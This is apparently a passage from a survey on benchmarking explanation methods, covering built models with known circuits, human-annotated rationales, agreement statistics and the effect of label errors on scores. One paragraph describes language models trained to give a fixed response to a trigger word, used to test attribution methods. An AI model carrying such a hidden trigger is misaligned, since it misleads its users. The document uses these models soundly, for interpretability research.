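Compiled transformers have weights unlike those of any trained network, so InterpBench uses them as templates for training new models. It copies a component's value from a run on one input into a run on another, in both the compiled model and the new one, and rewards the new model for matching the compiled model's output. It also penalises effects from components outside the circuit. Khan and colleagues describe the resulting weights and activations as close to those of naturally trained transformers.

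The similarity is limited because the training discourages backups. If another head compensated whenever a circuit component changed, the new model's output would no longer match the compiled model's. InterpBench has a clear list of edges partly because it suppresses the redundancy that makes real circuits hard to list. Its circuits are also small, with about two components on average and at most ten in the 84 that Khan and colleagues used.

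Mueller and colleagues trained a model in this way to perform IOI with a known circuit, and reported edge AUROC for ten methods. Ordinary models have no known circuit to compare against, so for those they used the circuit-model distance (CMD). To compute it, they keep the top-scoring edges as the circuit, replace the values on the rest with values from an altered text, and calculate *f*, the share of the full model's preference for the right name that the circuit recovers. CMD averages |1 − *f*| over circuits of different sizes, so 0 is best.

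| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 Small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP with integrated gradients, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, average values as replacement | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, learned values as replacement | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| UGS, a learned mask over edges | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, values from the altered text | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP with integrated gradients, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
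| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Node attribution with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Node attribution | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Exact activation patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The most surprising result is that exact patching is the best method on GPT-2 Small but the worst on the known circuit, where even EAP, which only approximates it, does better. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. Both could make the method miss edges. But noisy scores would normally bring AUROC closer to 0.5, so the value of 0.28, which means that circuit edges usually rank below the others, remains unexplained.

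Small differences in the AUROC column deserve little weight. If a circuit has 20 edges among thousands, the AUROC of random scores has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the 0.44 in the last row could easily come from random scores. The best seven methods are within 0.10 of each other on this one model.

Khan and colleagues later used InterpBench for a different task, giving AI agents a known circuit and asking them to explain what each component does. The best agent chose the correct role from five options for 79 percent of the components. Purpose-built models have a further advantage here, because an agent cannot recall the answer from published research, as it might for the IOI circuit in GPT-2.

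### Whether results carry over to ordinary models

The main objection to all these tests is that a method's performance on a built model may not predict its performance on an ordinary one. Lee and colleagues accept this limitation, but reply that only a built model is certain to behave as intended and that their units imitate behaviour found in real applications. Matuszek and colleagues claim only that their networks can show that a failure can happen and why, not how common it is, and they warn against using the results as a leaderboard.

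The objection therefore counts more against rankings of methods than against individual failures. One clear failure on a model with known workings refutes the claim that a method is always faithful, whereas a high score shows only that the method works on models like the one tested.

*XAI-Units* allows a direct check of rankings, because it includes trained networks for the same tasks. Ranking the seven methods by error on the hand-built and the trained version gives these rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

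| Task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Logical AND | 0.83 |
| Logical OR | 0.79 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.52 |
| One feature changes another's weight | 0.48 |

In the cancellation task, Shapley value sampling performed clearly best on the hand-built network, but integrated gradients and DeepLIFT did slightly better on the trained one. Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer gradients vanish. The comparison is imperfect because the reference scores for both versions come from the intended rule, which the trained networks followed only approximately. Some explanations may therefore have scored lower because they accurately reflected how a trained network departed from the rule.

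A better match comes from two language models that Lee and colleagues trained to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears. They made one model respond more reliably, but this weakened its other abilities. Five methods ranked in the same order on both models, with removal of single words first and integrated gradients last. But the scores differed widely. Removing single words put all the relevance on the trigger in the more reliable model and only 8 percent in the other. The two models also share a design and a training goal, which makes the rankings more likely to agree.

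The molecule networks provide evidence in the other direction. Matuszek and colleagues built another network from a standard type of layer to detect molecules that contain both fluorine bonded to another atom and a carbon–oxygen double bond. GNNExplainer and integrated gradients, which had been at opposite ends of the main results, both had an AUROC of 0.71, and the plain gradient had the highest at 0.79. In this network, the fluorine's neighbour matters only because it is there to receive a message, and the numbers that represent oxygen are all zero. Methods that alter an atom's features but leave the bonds in place therefore have little chance of detecting either atom. Changing how the weights implement a rule was enough to overturn the ranking, even though both designs were built by hand.

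For circuits, the built model's AUROC column has a rank correlation of about 0 with the CMD column for GPT-2 Small and 0.65 with the one for Qwen-2.5. The two CMD columns correlate only moderately (0.47), and exact patching causes much of the difference between them. So the built model predicts results on Qwen-2.5 at least as well as GPT-2 Small does. AUROC and CMD measure different things, so a low correlation could come from the metrics as easily as from the models. Reporting CMD for the built model would help to separate these causes.

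Carmichael and Scheirer test explanation methods on models that are trained on real datasets but whose workings are fully known. Each model's output is a sum of separate effects, some of them smooth curves and others small neural networks, and each effect depends on only a few features. Each effect's contribution to a prediction can therefore be calculated exactly. If an effect depends on two features jointly, as x₁x₂ does in x₁x₂ + x₃, the explanation's scores for x₁ and x₂ are added together before being compared with the product. Across these models and thousands of artificial ones, SHAP did best of the five methods tested, but every method became less accurate as the number of features and interactions grew. The approach cannot extend to most deep networks, because all their features interact and so form a single effect, which any explanation whose scores add up to the output would match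 perfectly.

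## Comparisons with features marked by people, and how far annotators agree

For most of the text and photographs that classifiers process, nobody planted the relevant features or built the model to a known design, so people have to mark the features. An annotator answers a question about the input, such as which words make a post offensive, usually without having seen the model. The conclusions that can be drawn from comparing an explanation with these marks depend on the question and on whether a second annotator would have answered it the same way.

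### Highlights, outlines and ratings

For text, annotators highlight the relevant words, called a rationale. Researchers commonly evaluate explanations with the metrics from ERASER, a benchmark published in 2020. Token F1, IOU-F1 and AUPRC measure how closely an explanation matches the rationale. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency instead test faithfulness by deleting words. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the evaluator removes the words that the explanation method selected, and sufficiency is the drop when the evaluator keeps only those words.

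HateBRXplain, a Portuguese counterpart of HateXplain, contains 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. Two experts labelled each comment as offensive or not and highlighted the words that justified their label. Two annotators who label a comment differently may therefore highlight different words without either making a mistake.

For images, annotators draw a box around an object or trace its outline. They mark where the object is, and nobody asks them which part of it shows what it is. ImageNet-S adds traced outlines to pictures from ImageNet. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, used 1,000 of these pictures to test 13 explanation methods on eight image networks. They first reduced each outline to the smallest box around it and played the pointing game, which checks whether the highest-scored pixel is inside. Then they measured relevance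 mass within the exact outline. These are some of their results for Grad-CAM and for VarGrad, which scores a pixel by how much its gradient varies over noisy copies of the picture:

| Network | Grad-CAM: peak in box | Grad-CAM: mass in outline | VarGrad: peak in box | VarGrad: mass in outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
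| MobileViT | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Random map | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

The boxes are so large that a random pixel falls inside 61 percent of the time, so a perfect score means only that the peak was always somewhere in a large box. Grad-CAM loses most of its lead when the outlines are used instead, and VarGrad equals or beats it on five of the eight networks.

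Nishankar and colleagues say the drop from 1.00 is due to the boxes, but they changed the metric along with the mask. Maps can always peak on the object and still place half their relevance elsewhere, so much of the drop might remain even if the pointing game had also used exact outlines. Running the pointing game with the outlines would separate the effect of the metric from that of the mask.

Annotators can also rate how important each part of the input is, but a scale with few levels leaves many parts tied. These ties caused serious problems in a fraud detection study described below.

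### Why a match with people shows plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg objected that human labels show what a model should do rather than what it does. Scoring explanations against these labels can therefore give the better one a lower score. In the abusive post from the first section, an annotator highlights "pathetic", "little" and "clown". If the classifier relies on "you", "pathetic" and "clown", an explanation that selects exactly those words gets a token F1 of 0.67. An explanation that selects the three highlighted words gets 1, although it wrongly includes "little" and omits "you".

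Explanation methods can also match human marks while revealing almost nothing about the prediction. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, compared 15 methods on boxes from ImageNet and outlines of cats and dogs. For each picture, they measured how similar a method's map for the correct class was to its map for a randomly chosen wrong class, with 1 meaning identical. They also computed faithfulness correlation, which compares the total relevance of random groups of pixels with the drop in output when those pixels are overwritten.

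| Method | Peak on the object | Similarity of the maps for two classes | Faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.86 | −0.002 |
| Expected Gaussian IG | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.207 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.000 |
| Deconvolution | 0.78 | 1.00 | −0.003 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.024 |

Guided backpropagation and deconvolution pass the class score back through the network and discard negative signals. Guided Grad-CAM combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. Expected Gaussian IG, which Kavak and Wachinger propose, averages integrated gradients over several random-noise starting images. The peak of the deconvolution map is on the object more often than the peak of the integrated gradients map, but the deconvolution map hardly changes with the class being explained, so it cannot show why the network chose one class over another.

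The class comparison is stronger evidence here than the correlations. Faithfulness correlation was below 0.08 for every method except Expected Gaussian IG, so a value near zero does not identify the bad ones. In the deletion test, deconvolution and guided backpropagation did better than integrated gradients, though they did worse when the pixels were added back. Kavak and Wachinger could run deconvolution, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM on only one of their two network designs, so small differences in the table mean little.

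Asking people whether an explanation is faithful does not establish whether it is. For *Disagreeing Rationales*, five annotators rated 40 explanations of hate speech predictions from 1 to 5. They saw the post, the predicted label and the highlighted words, and judged both whether the highlights made sense (plausibility) and whether they reflected what had influenced the model (faithfulness). Nothing they saw could tell them how faithful an explanation was. For a post mocking girls who join the Boy Scouts, three of the five still gave a 4 for faithfulness, while their ratings for plausibility ranged from 1 to 4.

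### The case for using human marks all the same

Jacovi and Goldberg object to treating plausibility as faithfulness, but their objection does not rule out measuring plausibility separately. Plausibility matters wherever people have to act on an explanation. A fraud investigator who cannot relate the highlighted evidence to anything they know will get little help from even a faithful explanation. But as with the judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a plausible explanation is only useful if other tests show that it is also faithful.

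Some systems are trained to match the human marks, including several hate speech classifiers that learn to pay attention to the words annotators highlighted. Comparing their attention with highlights on new posts is a valid test of whether this training worked, even if attention is a poor guide to what the classifiers use.

Human marks can also be evidence about faithfulness when other evidence links them to the model. On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the box in 55 percent of pictures, less often than a random pixel would. Occlusion, which tests the network's response directly, had its peak inside the box in 88 percent. This suggests that the object matters to the network, so the low score is evidence against Grad-CAM rather than a sign that the network relies on backgrounds.

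Finally, a mismatch can show where to look for a shortcut, such as the source tag in the horse pictures.

### Measuring agreement between annotators

All these uses assume that another annotator would make much the same marks. Suppose a second annotator highlights "pathetic", "clown" and "away" in the ten-word post. Both annotators highlight the same two words, each highlights one that the other does not, and neither highlights the remaining six, so they agree on eight words out of ten.

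Much of that agreement could be luck, because most words are unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the agreement that two people would reach if each kept their own rate of highlighting but chose words at random:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Each annotator highlights 30 percent of the words, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. The observed agreement is 0.80, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

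Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The observed disagreement is 0.2. Of the 20 decisions in total, 6 are "marked" and 14 "unmarked". The expected disagreement is the probability that two decisions drawn at random from these 20 differ, which is 2 × 6 × 14 / (20 × 19), or 0.44, so alpha is 0.55. Unlike kappa, which compares two people, alpha can handle any number of annotators and missing decisions. This suits HateXplain, where some posts have two rationales and others three.

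Pairwise IoU excludes words that neither annotator marked. The two annotators highlighted four different words between them and agreed on two, so IoU is 0.5. With more than two annotators, researchers average IoU over all pairs. The next table adds a version of the post with 90 more unmarked words, and the values expected if each annotator highlighted three of the original ten words at random.

| | 10 words | 100 words | 10 words, random highlights |
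|---|---|---|---|
| Share of words with the same decision | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

As the number of unmarked words grows, kappa and alpha approach the token F1 of the two sets of highlights, which is 0.67. IoU stays the same, but the IoU expected by chance depends on how much of the text people highlight. An alpha of at least 0.8 is commonly treated as near-perfect agreement, at least 0.6 as substantial and at least 0.4 as moderate. These cut-offs do not apply to IoU.

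*Disagreeing Rationales* reports these figures for the two hate speech datasets:

| | HateXplain | HateBRXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators per post | up to 3 crowdworkers | 2 experts |
| Alpha for labels | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Alpha for rationales | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Pairwise IoU of rationales | 0.35 | 0.67 |

Expertise may explain the higher agreement in HateBRXplain, but the task was also easier, with two labels instead of three. In HateXplain, two annotators explaining the same post agree, on average, on only about a third of the text that either of them highlights.

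### Agreement on image regions

Annotators who draw boxes or outlines may mark different numbers of objects, and it is not always clear which regions correspond. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2026), in *KαLOS finds Consensus*, therefore match the regions before computing alpha. Two regions can match only if their distance, such as 1 − IoU, is below a threshold. They set the threshold at the distance that is equally likely between annotations of the same image and between annotations of different images. Each matched group becomes one item in a table, and an annotator who marked nothing there gets the entry "no object".

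They tested the measure on simulated annotators whose errors were modeled on those in three real datasets. Agreement fell steadily as the errors grew, as it should. It also rose when they added annotators with the same error level, mostly over the first six to eight. Scores from datasets with different numbers of annotators are therefore hard to compare.

Reference masks usually have only one category, "relevant", which creates a further difficulty because alpha can then be 0 even when annotators agree on most items. Suppose one annotator marks three skin lesions and another marks two of them. The table has six entries, five of them "lesion" and one "no object". The annotators disagree on one item in three. Two entries drawn at random from the six also differ one time in three (2 × 5 × 1 / 30), so alpha is 0, the value for pure chance. A pixel-by-pixel alpha would count the skin that both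 annotators left unmarked as agreement, but this table has no entry for it.

Prokhorov and Kalinin (2026), in *Quantifying Annotation Agreement in Object Detection with Optimal Transport*, avoid the threshold by pairing up two sets of boxes so that the total penalty is as small as possible. A pair's penalty is larger the worse its boxes fit, and each unpaired box adds a fixed penalty. They divide the average penalty for annotations of the same image by the average for annotations of different images and subtract the result from 1, which gives a coefficient on the same scale as alpha.

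One of their datasets shows how much the instructions matter. Two groups of experts drew boxes around acne lesions in the same collection of face photographs. The first group drew about 13 boxes per face, while the second, which was told to mark more lesions, drew about 27.

To test the coefficient, Prokhorov and Kalinin moved boxes by increasing amounts and checked whether agreement fell at every step. Their method scored 0.998, where 1 means that agreement always fell, while F1 and alpha with a matching threshold both scored 0.790. Plain average IoU scored 0.993, so nearly all the improvement comes from dropping the threshold. The new method has a clear advantage only when boxes no longer overlap, because IoU is then zero however far apart they are. Its results also depend on the penalty chosen for unmatched boxes, and Prokhorov and Kalinin had no expert judgements of how serious each disagreement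 was. Neither new measure can be used on a dataset with only one annotation per image.

### Experts' ratings of fraudulent transactions

In *xFraud*, Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compare experts' ratings with explanations from a system that detects fraud at eBay. The system's graph links each transaction to a buyer, an email address, a payment method and a shipping address. A graph neural network predicts which transactions are fraudulent, and GNNExplainer scores the edges around a transaction. The comparison covers 18 fraudulent and 23 legitimate transactions, each in a graph with everything connected to it. These 41 graphs have about 82 edges on average.

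Five experts rated how important nodes were for the prediction, as 0 (low), 1 (medium) or 2 (high). At least two experts rated every node. Agreement averaged 0.53 over the ten pairs of experts and ranged from 0.31 to 0.77. Rao and colleagues do not name the statistic, but it evidently corrects for chance, because simulated experts who rated at random had an agreement of −0.006.

The experts had information only about nodes, so Rao and colleagues gave each edge the average rating of the two nodes it joins. An edge between two important nodes therefore counts as important even if the link itself means nothing. They then measured the top-k hit rate, here the share of a method's top *k* edges that are also among the experts' top *k*:

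| Method | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 15 | k = 20 | k = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.445 | 0.692 | 0.821 | 0.898 | 0.921 |
| Edge betweenness | 0.469 | 0.718 | 0.812 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Random weights | 0.127 | 0.454 | 0.602 | 0.695 | 0.791 |

Edge betweenness counts how many of the shortest paths between nodes run along an edge. It uses neither the fraud detector nor its prediction, yet it matched the experts slightly better than GNNExplainer at *k* = 5. Twelve other measures of edge centrality scored between 0.441 and 0.464. Rao and colleagues conclude that people and the explainer agree strongly, but this agreement is not evidence that GNNExplainer found what the detector used, because a method with no access to the detector agrees with the experts just as well. Experts and methods may simply both rate edges near the centre highly. Rao and colleagues observe that GNNExplainer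 gives the highest weights to the edges closest to the transaction.

They also combined GNNExplainer with edge betweenness, fitting the mixture on 21 graphs and testing it on the other 20. At *k* = 5, the better of two versions scored 0.4555, against 0.4554 for edge betweenness alone. The largest gain was at *k* = 10, from 0.782 to 0.811, but a test on only 20 graphs is weak evidence.

Ties make the hit rates at *k* = 5 hard to interpret. On average, about 21 edges per graph shared the experts' highest score. Rao and colleagues drew the experts' top five at random from the tied edges, repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. In a graph with 21 tied edges, each has a 5/21 chance of being drawn. Whichever five edges a method ranks first, it can therefore expect at most 5 × 5/21 hits:

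expected hit rate at 5 ≤ (5 × 5/21) / 5 = 5/21 ≈ 0.24

Even a method that agreed perfectly with the experts could not expect more than 0.24 on such a graph.

The reported averages are higher because the number of ties varies between graphs. If half the graphs had 5 tied edges and half had 37, the average would still be 21, but the limits would be 1 and 0.14, which average 0.57. Without the number of ties in each graph, a reader can't tell how close 0.445 is to the best possible result. Rao and colleagues consider the hit rate meaningful as long as *k* is no larger than about 20. But in a graph with 21 ties, the random draw matters most when *k* is small, so small values are the worst choice.

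The figures for the random baseline are also inconsistent. In a graph with *E* edges, a random ranking has an expected hit rate of *k*/*E*, or 1 if *k* is larger than *E*. Going from *k* = 5 to *k* = 10 can at most double this rate, but the reported value more than triples, from 0.127 to 0.454, so at least one of the two figures is not what random rankings would produce. If 0.454 is correct, the baseline at *k* = 5 should be at least 0.227, and GNNExplainer's lead over it shrinks from 0.32 to at most 0.22. Comparing only pairs of edges that the experts rated differently would have set the chance level at 0.5 for every graph, without random draws.

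### Turning several people's marks into one mask

Rao and colleagues averaged their experts' ratings. When annotators highlight different words, researchers have to decide which ones go into the mask. A majority mask keeps the words that most annotators marked, a union mask keeps every word that anyone marked, and a soft mask weights each word by the share of annotators who marked it.

*Disagreeing Rationales* includes a post attacking people who support immigration and refugees. Two annotators called it hate speech and the other called it offensive. Their highlights were:

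| Words | Marked by | Soft mask |
|---|---|---|
| immigration, islamic, progressives, globalists | all three | 1 |
| illegal, liberal | two | 0.67 |
| culture, refugees, idiot | only the annotator who chose "offensive" | 0.33 |

The majority mask has six words and the union mask has nine. The majority mask leaves out "idiot", the plainest insult in the post, although that word may well be why one annotator found the post offensive rather than hateful.

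Two versions of the same classifier explain this post differently. One learned from majority masks, and it selects exactly the six majority words and predicts hate speech. The other learned from soft masks, and it selects all nine words and predicts "offensive". Which explanation scores higher depends on how the evaluator combines the marks:

| Explanation | IoU with the majority mask | IoU with the union mask | Average IoU with each annotator | Similarity to the soft mask |
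|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six words | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Nine words | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The last column assumes equal scores for the selected words. The two explanations get nearly the same results with the soft mask, which seems reasonable when each reflects a reading that some annotators share.

Each way of combining marks has weaknesses. A union mask can only grow as annotators are added, so its size depends on their number as well as on the text. A majority mask requires at least three annotators. With the two experts of HateBRXplain, a word that only one of them marked has a share of exactly 0.5, so a cut-off of 0.5 produces the union mask if it includes that value and a mask of the words that both marked if it doesn't. A soft mask avoids the cut-off, but with three annotators it has only four possible values. It also can't be used directly with AUROC or IoU, which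 need a yes-or-no mark for every word.

### Two models that change places

The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of mask. *Disagreeing Rationales* compares two ways of using highlights to train BERT models. Masked rationale prediction (MRP) first trains the model to fill in hidden parts of the rationale, and then trains it to classify posts. Supervised rational attention (SRA) trains the model to classify posts and to match its attention to the rationale at the same time. In both cases, the model's attention weights serve as the relevance scores. These are the results for some of the models on HateXplain:

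| Training method | Mask used in training | IOU-F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRP | majority | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.745 |
| MRP | union | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.239 |
| SRA | majority | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 |
| SRA | union | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.764 |
| SRA | random words | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 |
| SRA | soft (better of two versions) | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 |

In the first two rows, the MRP model trained on union masks does far better than the one trained on majority masks by IOU-F1, but far worse by AUPRC.

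The two models can differ in IOU-F1 despite having nearly the same token F1, because IOU-F1 applies a threshold of 0.5, which for a single selection corresponds to a token F1 of 0.67. Suppose two models both average a token F1 of 0.5. One that scores 0.5 on every post never reaches the threshold, while one that scores 1 on half the posts and 0 on the rest reaches it half the time. The MRP model trained on majority masks is probably closer to the first case, with many selections that fall just short of the threshold.

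The low AUPRC is harder to explain. HateXplain's annotators highlighted about 24 percent of the words, so an AUPRC of 0.239 is no better than a random ranking would get. Yet the same model's token F1 of 0.534 is well above the roughly 0.39 it would get by selecting every word. A single ranking could produce both results only if the highlighted words were usually near the bottom of a long selection. Different masks are a more likely cause, since the paper's appendix defines AUPRC with soft masks and the other two metrics with sets of words. The reversal would then come from both the masks and the metrics.

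The two MRP models differ much less on the deletion tests than on IOU-F1 and AUPRC, though the first model is slightly better on both deletion tests. Removing the selected words lowered the first model's confidence by 0.479 and the second's by 0.421. Keeping only those words lowered confidence by 0.067 and 0.099, respectively.

A model that learned from randomly sampled words has the highest IOU-F1 in the table. Its lead over the model trained on majority masks is only 0.018, and each result comes from a single training run, so their order could easily change. Even a tie would cast doubt on IOU-F1 as a measure of how well a model has learned people's reasons. AUPRC, by contrast, ranks the random version last among the SRA models in the table.

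The evidence is mixed for the conclusion in *Disagreeing Rationales* that both kinds of metric, those based on selected words and those based on graded scores, favour models trained on softer masks. On HateXplain, the better soft version of SRA had the highest token F1 and AUPRC, but it also learned from the spread of the annotators' labels, so the mask was not the only difference. On HateBRXplain, the SRA model trained on the standard mask was best on all three metrics, with an IOU-F1 of 0.716 against 0.429 for the better soft version.

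Across all the models, the correlation between IOU-F1 and AUPRC was 0.01 on HateXplain and 0.35 on HateBRXplain. With only about ten models, the true correlation on HateXplain could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.6. The reversal shows that the two metrics can disagree sharply about a pair of models, but there are too few models to show how often that happens.

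## What errors in human marks do to the scores

When two annotators disagree about whether a word is relevant, one of them may be wrong, or the text may support both readings. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) similarly separates the uncertainty that even error-free class labels can have from the errors that labelling adds. The effect of errors is easiest to calculate if every feature is either relevant or irrelevant and some features are marked incorrectly in the reference mask. The effect on the evaluation scores then depends on whether the errors are related to the relevance scores.

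### Random errors

Let α be the share of marked features that are truly irrelevant, and β the share of unmarked features that are truly relevant. Let A be the AUROC that an explanation method would get against a mask without errors. To find its AUROC against the actual mask, draw one marked and one unmarked feature at random. There are four cases:

| Marked feature is truly | Unmarked feature is truly | Probability | Chance that the marked feature scores higher |
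|---|---|---|---|
| relevant | irrelevant | (1 − α)(1 − β) | A |
| relevant | relevant | (1 − α)β | ½ |
| irrelevant | irrelevant | α(1 − β) | ½ |
| irrelevant | relevant | αβ | 1 − A |

The last column assumes that the errors are independent of the scores. In other words, the relevant features that annotators missed have the same distribution of scores as those they marked, and the irrelevant features they marked by mistake have the same distribution as those they left unmarked. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

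measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − α − β) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove this relation for classifiers and mislabelled examples.

If α is 0.2 and β is 0.05, the factor is 0.75. A perfect method then scores 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.875, and a method with a true AUROC of 0.80 scores 0.725. The better method's lead shrinks from 0.20 to 0.15. If results vary as much between posts as before, an evaluator needs about 1.8 times as many posts (1/0.75²) to establish the difference with the same confidence. When α + β = 1, marked features are no more likely to be relevant than unmarked ones, and every method scores 0.5.

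An evaluator who knew α and β could reverse the calculation to recover the true AUROC. However, Menon and colleagues point out that determining α and β from the corrupted labels requires further assumptions.

The value of α depends on how rare the relevant features are, as well as on how careful the annotators are. Suppose annotators miss 20 percent of the relevant words and wrongly mark 5 percent of the irrelevant ones:

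| Truly relevant words | α | β | Measured AUROC, perfect method | Measured AUROC, true AUROC of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 0.86 | 0.002 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

In the last row, 10 of a text's 1,000 words are relevant. The annotators mark eight of these and about 50 of the other 990, so about six in seven marks are wrong. A perfect method can therefore get an AUROC of 0.89 on one dataset and 0.57 on another, even if both were annotated equally carefully, so comparing AUROCs across datasets is risky.

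Menon and colleagues prove the same relation for balanced error, the average of the false positive rate and the miss rate at a given cut-off. They also present evidence that it is essentially the only measure of yes-or-no decisions that evaluators can optimise without knowing the error rates. With token F1, by contrast, random errors can reverse the order of two explanations. Suppose 10 of a text's 100 words are relevant. One explanation selects six words, all relevant, and another selects 20, including all ten relevant ones. Their true F1 scores are 0.75 and 0.67. If annotators miss two relevant words and wrongly mark nine others, they mark 17 words in total. With the errors spread evenly, the first selection contains 4.8 marked words on average and the second contains 9, so the F1 scores become about 0.42 and 0.49.

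Random errors can even reverse an AUROC ranking if some items are harder to annotate than others. In the next example, half the posts are clear, with a factor (1 − α − β) of 0.9, and half are ambiguous, with a factor of 0.3:

| | Clear posts | Ambiguous posts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method P, true AUROC | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.750 |
| Method Q, true AUROC | 0.750 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| Method P, measured | 0.860 | 0.530 | 0.695 |
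| Method Q, measured | 0.725 | 0.605 | 0.665 |

Q is better overall, but its advantage is on the ambiguous posts, where errors in the human marks remove most of it from the measured scores. The scores therefore rank the methods correctly within each group of posts but incorrectly on average.

### Errors that annotators share

Annotators' errors may also be related to the scores, for example because a feature that attracts people's attention also gets a high score from some methods. Suppose that of ten features, *a* to *j*, only *a*, *b* and *c* are truly relevant. The annotators overlook *c* and mark *d*, which is striking but irrelevant. One method ranks *a*, *b*, *d* and *c* first, in that order, and the other correctly ranks *a*, *b* and *c* ahead of *d*.

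| Ranking | AUROC, true mask (*a*, *b*, *c*) | AUROC, annotators' mask (*a*, *b*, *d*) |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *d*, *c*, … | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, … | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The correct method ranks *c* above *d*, which counts as an error in one of the 21 pairs, so it scores 20/21, or about 0.95. The method that treats the distractor as relevant gets a perfect score.

The formula for random errors would be misleading here. One of the three marked features is irrelevant and one of the seven unmarked features is relevant, so α is 1/3 and β is 1/7. If these errors were random, the correct method would score 0.76 on average. It actually scores 0.95, even though only the systematic error reverses the order of the methods. High scores for good methods are therefore no evidence that the marks are accurate.

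Agreement statistics can't reveal this kind of error. As Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst observe, they measure whether annotators are consistent with one another, not whether they are correct. Compare two groups of three annotators marking the same ten features:

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Cohen's kappa | Majority mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared error | *a*, *b*, *d* | *a*, *b*, *d* | *a*, *b*, *d* | 1.00 | *a*, *b*, *d* |
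| Separate errors | *b*, *c*, *e* | *a*, *c*, *f* | *a*, *b*, *g* | 0.05 | *a*, *b*, *c* |

The annotators in the first group agree perfectly on a wrong mask. Those in the second group agree only slightly more than chance would predict, but their majority mask is correct because each annotator makes different mistakes.

Adding annotators can make a shared error more likely to appear in the majority vote. If each annotator independently has a 20 percent chance of marking the distractor, a majority marks it 10 percent of the time with three annotators and 6 percent with five. If each has a 60 percent chance, the rate instead increases from 65 percent with three annotators to 68 percent with five.

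The risk of a misleading score is greatest when an explanation method tends to pick the same features as people, whether or not the model uses them. The agreement between edge betweenness and the experts in the *xFraud* comparison may be an example.

### The human ceiling

If annotators disagree, an explanation method should not be expected to match their marks perfectly. A common reference point is the human ceiling, the score one annotator gets when compared with the others.

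Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared seven methods for explaining chest X-ray classifiers with a human benchmark in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. One group of radiologists outlined the signs of disease to provide the reference masks, and a separate group provided the benchmark. The two metrics were overlap with the outlines and whether the highest-scored point fell inside them. Grad-CAM generally located disease best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the second group of radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on findings that were small or had complex shapes.

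This is strong evidence that a clinician should not treat the heatmaps as a radiologist's outline. It is weaker evidence that the heatmaps misrepresent the classifiers, because the classifiers may use only part of a finding. The human benchmark shows only that the outlines are reproducible, so disagreement among radiologists is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

A method can score above the human ceiling, despite the name. Suppose each annotator decides correctly on 80 percent of words and errs independently on the rest. Two annotators make the same decision on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of words, but a perfect method matches each of them on 80 percent. Shared errors can instead put a correct method below the ceiling, as in the distractor example, where the annotators who all mark *d* have a human ceiling of 1.

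Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst describe "label convergence", a related quantity from their earlier work, as an upper bound on the performance of object detectors. It is estimated from images with several annotators. They report that current detectors are already within its confidence interval and conclude that label quality is limiting progress. They also call label convergence a proxy for human performance, but the 80 percent example shows why such a proxy need not be an upper bound.

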